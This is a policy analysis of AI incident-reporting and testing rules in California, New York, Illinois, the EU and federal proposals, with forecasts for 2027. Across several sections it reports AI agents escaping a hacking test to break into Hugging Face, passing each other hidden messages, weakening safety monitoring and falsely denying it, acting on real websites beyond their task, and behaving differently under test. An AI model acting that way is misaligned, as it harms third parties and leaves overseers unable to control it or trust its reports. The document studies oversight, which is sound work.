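AI companies differ most from chemical manufacturers in how much they test. Anthropic has run hacking tests on its models since February 2025, before SB 53 existed. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They have a commercial reason to run some of these tests, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to customers who need to fix them. The same result can therefore reveal a hazard and advertise the product, whereas a chemical company gains nothing by announcing that its solvent causes tumours.

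Companies also sometimes correct their own safety reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report that corrected an earlier one and revealed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models while filters against biological weapons were off. The report also described a separate lapse, in which a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this lapse from an outside tip in April 2026, which shows that even a company that tests a great deal can miss problems on its own platforms.

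When publication is voluntary, the company decides what to include. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by leaving out risk assessments it had promised. The law lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow those frameworks. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction.

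In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers for the next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under another policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its work on serious risks.

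OpenAI did not hide Astra's hacking ability, since it gave the model the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the category most relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face. A missing assessment makes it harder to compare one model with the next, but it does not prove that OpenAI was hiding a bad result, and the company's technical report had discussed loss of control at length.

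The Midas Project could spot the gap because OpenAI had published a list of what it would assess, just as DeVito and colleagues could count overdue drug trials from a public registry. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, so embarrassment may have more effect. The fine also gives developers an incentive to promise less, since a developer that delivers two of four promised assessments can be fined, while one that promised only two may not be. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar problem with disclosure rules that discourage companies from testing.

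Anthropic's dispute in November concerned evidence that an outside organization, METR, had seen. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up too.

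Car makers and drug companies had also objected that disclosure would help their rivals, but Anthropic added a safety reason. That reason is plausible, because details of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor build more dangerous models sooner. The redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered without seeing the redacted passages.

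Despite the redactions, METR also reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR saw Anthropic's data only because the company agreed to show them, much as testers in early 2024 could visit only those dairies whose owners let them in. Drug companies, by contrast, had been required by law to supply the FDA files that Turner and colleagues used.

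## The AI reporting rules now in force and what they miss

No American law gives a regulator the kind of access to an AI company's tests that the FDA has to drug trials. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a narrow class of disasters and publish summaries of their safety work. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of a similar law in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

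Each of these regimes requires companies to tell a regulator when something has gone badly wrong. The largest companies must also write a safety framework, a plan for testing models and controlling their risks, and give some account of the results. A company can fully meet one of these duties while breaking the other.

### Who has to report an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, or has started training one that will need that many. The developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But a developer that doesn't report can be fined under the Act only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's legislature copied the definitions and this gap when it rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026.

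| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Generally more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What triggers a report | Deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, or some kinds of deception by a model | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
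| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code |
| Who may read the report | Officials, with an anonymised public summary each year from 2027 | Officials, with an anonymised yearly report to state leaders from 2028 | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
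| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Illinois uses definitions and thresholds close to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, written before the governor signed the bill, reported a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $3 million.

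California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer has learned enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A company there therefore cannot gain time by putting off a conclusion. Neither state requires developers to search their records for incidents, so the reporting period may never begin for a company that doesn't look.

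Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Most events qualify only after someone has died or been injured, so the rule usually doesn't require a warning before anyone is hurt.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

California said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident show how the state could reach that view.

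| What SB 53 counts | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but nobody reported harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt |
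| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the last clause can apply without actual harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring that behaviour out, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, so the exclusion might not apply. The models had also left each other messages in the company's internal software. Officials would still have to decide whether this was deception aimed at OpenAI and whether it showed a "materially" greater risk of catastrophe, a term the law does not define.

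The same clause better fits the agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, since one of them falsely denied doing so. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI told the state about those agents.

Earlier proposals would have covered more incidents. Amendments limited some of the categories to actual harm and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed that bill.

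New York's law would probably not have changed the outcome, because its four categories of reportable event are the same as California's. Its deadline is shorter, though. If the break-in had qualified and OpenAI had established the facts on 21 July, the day the break-in became public, the company would have had until 24 July to report it in New York and until 5 August in California.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking, though a break-in might count if it seriously harmed property or breached privacy law. The Act also excludes models used for research before they go on the market, so a company could dispute whether the duty to report covers a test of an unreleased model.

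The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is clearer. It explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the Code and accepted responsibility on 21 July, so its deadline was 26 July at the latest.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August. Kara adds that the EU does not require outside investigations of such incidents, or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

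### What companies must test and publish

SB 53 requires more disclosure about planned safety work than about accidents. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

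California's law leaves the choice of tests to developers. According to the Assembly's analysis, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company could comply while promising very few assessments, as long as it covered the required topics and did not mislead anyone. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

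Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. This preserves the original for an investigator, but readers can't check the justification.

Large developers must also send California, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if the company has assessed that danger.

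New York has a rule that resembles Europe's "no data, no market" principle for chemicals. From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The state opened its registration website on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

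The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each model, but they must publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. European officials may therefore learn more than Californian officials, while the public depends more on the American laws for information.

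Illinois will require the independent audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and no other state requires such audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company publishes a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report and gives the state the full report on request.

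The usefulness of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Levi and colleagues describe them as checks on whether a company complies with the law. Crowell & Moring say the auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a weak framework.

### The federal government's voluntary rules

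No federal law requires AI companies in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models, though bills are before Congress. The Trump administration has relied on guidance and promises. Its documents call AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term for all AI (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian computer networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

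Under its definition, a control incident happens when an agent takes a "significant" action that nobody told it to take, and so breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. The action can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

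The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition, because OpenAI had asked its models to pass a test, not to attack another company. Hoefer points out that the visa applications one of Anthropic's models sent to the real State Department website also fit. Both events count whether or not they killed or injured anyone.

The federal definition is narrower than California's in one respect, because it focuses on failures of control. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a hospital, the agencies treat the attack as instructed and therefore not primarily as a control incident. Under SB 53, the same attack could be reportable if the harm were great enough.

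The word "significant" leaves companies a lot of discretion. The document has them set their own severity criteria and lists a common scoring system as future work. Until one exists, two companies could have identical accidents and report different totals. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people in May, also lists sharing incident information as future work.

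Some of the advice addresses what went wrong in 2026. The agencies recommend restricting an agent's internet access to an approved list of sites and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. After an incident, companies should tell those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

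The White House has used firmer language. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way to disclose them.

AI companies had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

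The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. They will still have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, which is an advantage of a voluntary agreement. But a company can leave the accord, and it gives the public no right to see what the auditors find.

State law could make federal guidance binding on some companies. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but if it does and fails to meet that standard, it breaks state law. OpenAI had asked California to accept the European code in the same way, but SB 53 allows only federal substitutes.

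### Securities and data-breach laws

Older laws cover some AI incidents because of who was harmed. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The rule concerns attacks that affect the company's own systems or data. If Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, found that Claude had broken into a small business, the rule would not necessarily require it to tell anyone. Nor would the rule require the small business to disclose the break-in, unless its shares were publicly traded.

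All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. These laws could apply if an AI model broke into a company's systems and copied customers' records, but might not if it took only the answers to a test. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers about its product's safety, much as Eliot Spitzer used New York's fraud law against GSK.

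Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if no personal data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed. Regulators may find this information most useful during testing.

### The argument over thresholds and secrecy

A narrow reporting threshold keeps officials from receiving more reports than they can read. Anthropic searched about 481 million records when it looked for further break-ins. If one record in 100,000 contained some minor unexpected action, a duty to report every such action would have produced about 4,800 reports from that search alone. NHTSA had trouble screening far fewer complaints about cars.

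Simple thresholds also let companies know in advance whether a law applies to them. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use but cannot know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. When the state's technology department recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, as it must every year from 2027, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them.

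There are also serious reasons to keep reports secret. A report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, and California's legislators found that publishing reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also write more candidly if rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read their reports.

These arguments support withholding the details of an attack, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of attacks or the number of test runs in which attacks occurred. Neither California nor New York requires a count of those test runs. California's first yearly summary could be very short, since even the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. If the summary gives a total of zero, a reader might think that nothing went wrong in 2026.

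Kara's brief argues for wider reporting and proposes seven changes.

| Kara's proposal | The gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | SB 53 mostly waits until someone is hurt |
| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigations were voluntary and limited |
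| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | SB 53 has no rule on keeping records of what a model did |
| Try out a safe harbor for early and candid reports | A candid report can help someone sue the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and spread the lessons | SB 53 does not make a company tell other developers what it learned |

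Making AI agents traceable and keeping records should probably come first, because the other proposals depend on them. Investigators cannot reconstruct an attack if the logs have been deleted, and victims cannot notify an agent's developer if they cannot identify it. Neither change would give officials more reports than they can handle.

The safe harbor is harder to design. A careless developer could escape the consequences of an accident by admitting to it quickly if the safe harbor covered every penalty, but with too little protection, lawyers would still advise companies against being candid. That may be why Kara suggests piloting it.

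Even with all seven changes, a reporting duty on developers would miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that a company that lets people download its model often cannot see what they do with it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the businesses that build and run AI agents, and the law to consider how independently a system acts as well as the computing power used to train it.

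That would cover many small companies, including some with nobody to write a report. But under the present threshold, if better methods let a developer use only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as those now covered, none of the three state laws would apply to it, though it would be just as dangerous. California encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

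*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, and that a law requiring companies to produce evidence can help with both problems. The report also says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and has stronger ways to check what companies tell it.

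Several people who worked on the report can now act on this advice in their new jobs. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI.

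## What the older cases predict for mandatory AI evaluation reports

American AI developers must report some disasters, but no law requires them to put a model through a particular test. Several proposals in Congress would require such tests. The nine mandates and six stalled cases give a rough idea of how far those proposals might get, if AI resembles the older industries closely enough.

### AI's score on the six conditions

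| Condition | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable harm | Met | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal |
| Outside measurement | Partly met | The Midas Project counted OpenAI's missing assessments, but outsiders need permission to test unreleased models |
| Split or buyers | Met | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since volunteered incident reports |
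| State or foreign rules | Met | California and the EU have laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January |
| Exposed records | Absent | Employees have spoken out, but no lawsuit or leak appears to have produced company records of dangerous behaviour |
| Existing power | Partly met | The government has some leverage over developers, but no law written for the purpose |

The score for traceable harm is generous, because nobody died in the 2026 break-ins, unlike in most of the harms that preceded the older mandates. But a single cow with BSE counted as a yes in the Creekstone case, so the break-ins have to count too.

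Insiders have come close to meeting the fifth condition, but they have offered opinions rather than the kind of documents DuPont's opponents needed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom accused the company of putting its near-term interests ahead of safety. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

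The last condition is the hardest to score. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could try this again without Congress, but a successor could revoke the order just as quickly.

Total scores differed little between the nine mandates, which averaged 3.3 yes answers, and the six stalled cases, which averaged 3.0. A better comparison is with the four older cases that met all three of the conditions AI clearly meets. Three of them ended in a mandate (the 2007 law on trial results, the 2016 chemicals law and the 2021 order on automated cars), and Creekstone did not. Four cases are very few, and this combination of conditions is of interest only because AI has it.

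The three federal mandates also came two to eight years after state action. Congress acted on drug trials two years after Maine did, and on chemicals eight years after the 2008 state laws. NHTSA issued its crash order seven years after California began collecting crash reports from driverless test cars. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so a federal law by the end of 2027 would roughly match the fastest of the three.

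### What the proposals would require

Congress has three main proposals for frontier AI. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan has a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a current Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

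According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would therefore impose a duty to look for hazards, which California's law largely leaves out. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations for the evaluations, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. MONITOR would require approval before release, and FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

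Companies would also have to tell the regulator more. The SAFE outline includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The July version of FRONTIER had a new Under Secretary of Commerce receive incident reports and required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Under MONITOR, a company would presumably have to show the government its test results to win approval.

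Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan of his own on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what it would require:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block a model
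- outside evaluators inside each company, with "roughly employee-like access"
- a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one
- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry

Amodei's plan covers looking for hazards and reporting them, but the most sensitive information would go only to evaluators or regulators, not to the public. Neither Stanton's account of the plan nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to keep records.

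None of the proposals will become law quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January die, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. If SAFE passed, most of its measures would take another 18 months to start.

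### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued big developers can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models cannot.

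He is right about fixed costs. If the required tests cost 20 million dollars a year, a developer with 50 billion dollars in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on testing, one with 500 million would spend 4%, and one with 50 million would spend 40%. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that 50 million dollars was the revenue floor in a federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

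The obvious answer is to raise the floor and keep the computing threshold, which already leaves most small custom models outside the state laws. But the exempted models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's objection will get stronger if legislators extend the rules to smaller developers, as some safety advocates want.

A company can also capture a law by making it weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November plan does include a power to block models. Legislators would benefit from reading a company's draft bills as closely as the bills it endorses.

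According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks had also objected in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true, and Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei replies that one company's restraint does not protect the public from a competitor that shows none. His argument works for testing and pacing but is weaker for disclosure, because a company can publish its own incident counts whatever its competitors do.

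### Predictions for 2027

The percentages below are rough judgements based on a small number of cases.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| No American developer will have a legal duty to put a model through a government-approved test before release | 80% | Wrong if such a duty takes effect by 31 December 2027 |
| A new state or federal law will clearly require reports of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, even if nobody is hurt | 65% | New York's session usually ends in June, and California's governor must act on most bills by mid-October |
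| A federal law will require frontier developers to report incidents | 30% | Sponsors reintroduce their bills from January, and the last good chance is the defence bill in December |
| If such a federal law passes, it will override some state rules on the same subject | 65% | The text the president signs |
| No American regulator will publish an incident report that names the developer | 90% | California can publish its first yearly summary from 1 January |

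**Reporting duties can come before compulsory tests.** In chemicals, the duty to report known risks came 40 years before regulators had a workable power to order tests. NHTSA made companies report crashes of automated cars without first requiring a test of the driving software. Medicines followed the opposite order, with Congress requiring evidence of safety in 1938. The EU already has both duties for AI.

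The American pattern is likely to be more like those of chemicals and cars. A company can report a break-in before anyone agrees on how to measure danger in advance, but a test requirement needs methods and trained testers. Even if the president signed SAFE on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. FRONTIER could more easily prove this prediction wrong, because its July version gave the regulator only 180 days to write the main rules. The administration could also impose tests under existing powers. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as in effect formalising what the administration does now.

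**Reporting thresholds are likely to widen after an event that falls outside them.** Legislators tend to close an embarrassing gap while people remember it, and companies win exemptions later. After the Firestone tire failures, Congress made car makers report foreign recalls, and in 2016 regulators extended the rule on reporting trial results to cover unapproved drugs. But NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in 2025, and EPA has proposed exemptions from PFAS reporting.

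The Hugging Face break-in should still be recent enough to influence lawmakers in 2027. OpenAI has asked California for a wider law, and in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Federal drafts were already moving in this direction before the break-in. Under the June draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, although the draft left out deception by a model, which the state laws include. In the July version of FRONTIER, three of the four kinds of incident required no harm, and companies had 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

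The list of companies covered may not grow in the same way. The July bill would have let the regulator exempt more developers by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending.

**The older cases predict a federal law and a fight over whether it should override state laws.** That fight dates back to at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. FRONTIER's July version was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier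 models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, though that will probably change if one of them gets close to passing. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but they would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. Stanton quotes one professor who expects the administration to veto any regulation, and another who thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Overriding state laws is an obvious concession to offer Republicans, and Congress did override some state rules in both 2007 and 2016.

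The state laws also place a lighter burden on AI companies than the chemical industry faced. California, New York and Illinois use similar definitions, so one compliance team can handle all three. The pressure for a federal law should grow as Illinois's compulsory audits approach in 2028, which is a reason to expect one after 2027.

A deadly accident would change this forecast more than anything else. If an AI system killed several Americans and people could trace the deaths to it, Congress would seem about as likely as not to pass a reporting law within six months. The TREAD Act took 12 weeks, but Sandy Hook led to no law. A law passed that quickly would probably be narrow.

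The older cases predict that regulators will keep much of the data in mandatory AI evaluation reports confidential. Regulators did this with data on cars and dairy herds even after reporting became compulsory. The Toxics Release Inventory is the main exception, but SB 53 follows the more common pattern. Companies may still publish their own accounts, which would not refute the prediction.

### Where AI differs from the older industries

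AI models change within months, whereas drugs and cars stay on sale for years. OpenAI made three major releases between May and September 2026, counting a preview. At that rate it would make about 13 during the 18 months before most of SAFE took effect. If Congress wrote particular tests into a statute, they would soon be out of date. This favours incident reports, which don't depend on the model, and a regulator that can revise its tests. Frequent releases also give legislators more accidents to react to.

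Unsettled testing methods make delay more likely. Opponents of reporting livestock emissions cited the lack of a reliable method, and AI companies could do the same. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports FRONTIER, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than any law. He wants independent verifiers to compete instead. Competition could improve the tests, but developers might choose the most lenient verifier.

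In a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since only about five frontier companies need testing. But it warns that how well a test requirement works depends on the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. An understaffed centre would either delay releases or approve them without adequate testing.

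Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. This makes a good result less convincing and strengthens the case for collecting reports from ordinary use.

Support from leading companies makes an earlier law more likely. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. OpenAI took less than a year to go from lobbying against SB 53 to asking for a stronger version, while the chemical industry took 20 years to support a stronger law.

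But this support may help less in Washington than the chemical industry's did. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials see AI leaders as a growing political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Companies that ask for a law also get to help write it, so their support makes a law more likely but not stronger.

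AI companies, however, can argue more plausibly than any of the older industries could that regulation would hand a strategic technology to a rival power, in this case China. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better protection against theft. Whether or not this would work, the China argument applies mainly to rules that slow development, such as waiting periods and approval before release. Reporting a break-in takes a few days of staff time and does not delay development. The argument should therefore hold back rules on testing and pacing more than rules on incident reports, but it also gives officials another reason to keep those reports secret.

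It could even help reporting in one respect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions in a footnote White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. American officials would have little to say on it unless developers told them about incidents.

### Two ways a law could reduce measurement

A duty to disclose can discourage testing unless the law also requires testing. SB 53 has some of this weakness because it leaves the choice of tests to developers. Anthropic's first search in July found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. If Anthropic had done a tenth as many runs, it would have had about a 55% chance of finding none, assuming the same rate of break-ins and independent runs. A less careful company could therefore make its record look better by testing less.

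All three December proposals would reduce this problem by requiring evaluations. But Congress might drop the tests to win votes and keep only the reporting, much as California dropped independent audits from SB 53. If that happens, the law should at least make companies report how many tests they ran.

A safe harbor with no end date can also do harm. EPA's open-ended promise not to sue livestock farms gave their owners little reason to mind a 21-year delay. Congress could make the same mistake by protecting AI developers from penalties until the government agrees on evaluation standards. Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

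A safe harbor that expired after two years, whether or not the standards were finished, would give developers a reason to help finish them. It should protect only companies that report promptly and keep their logs. OpenAI's plan includes liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor, but the institute notes that the plan leaves legislators to turn this principle into a workable standard. Any clause that protects companies until an agency finishes its work will deserve particular attention when sponsors reintroduce their bills in January.
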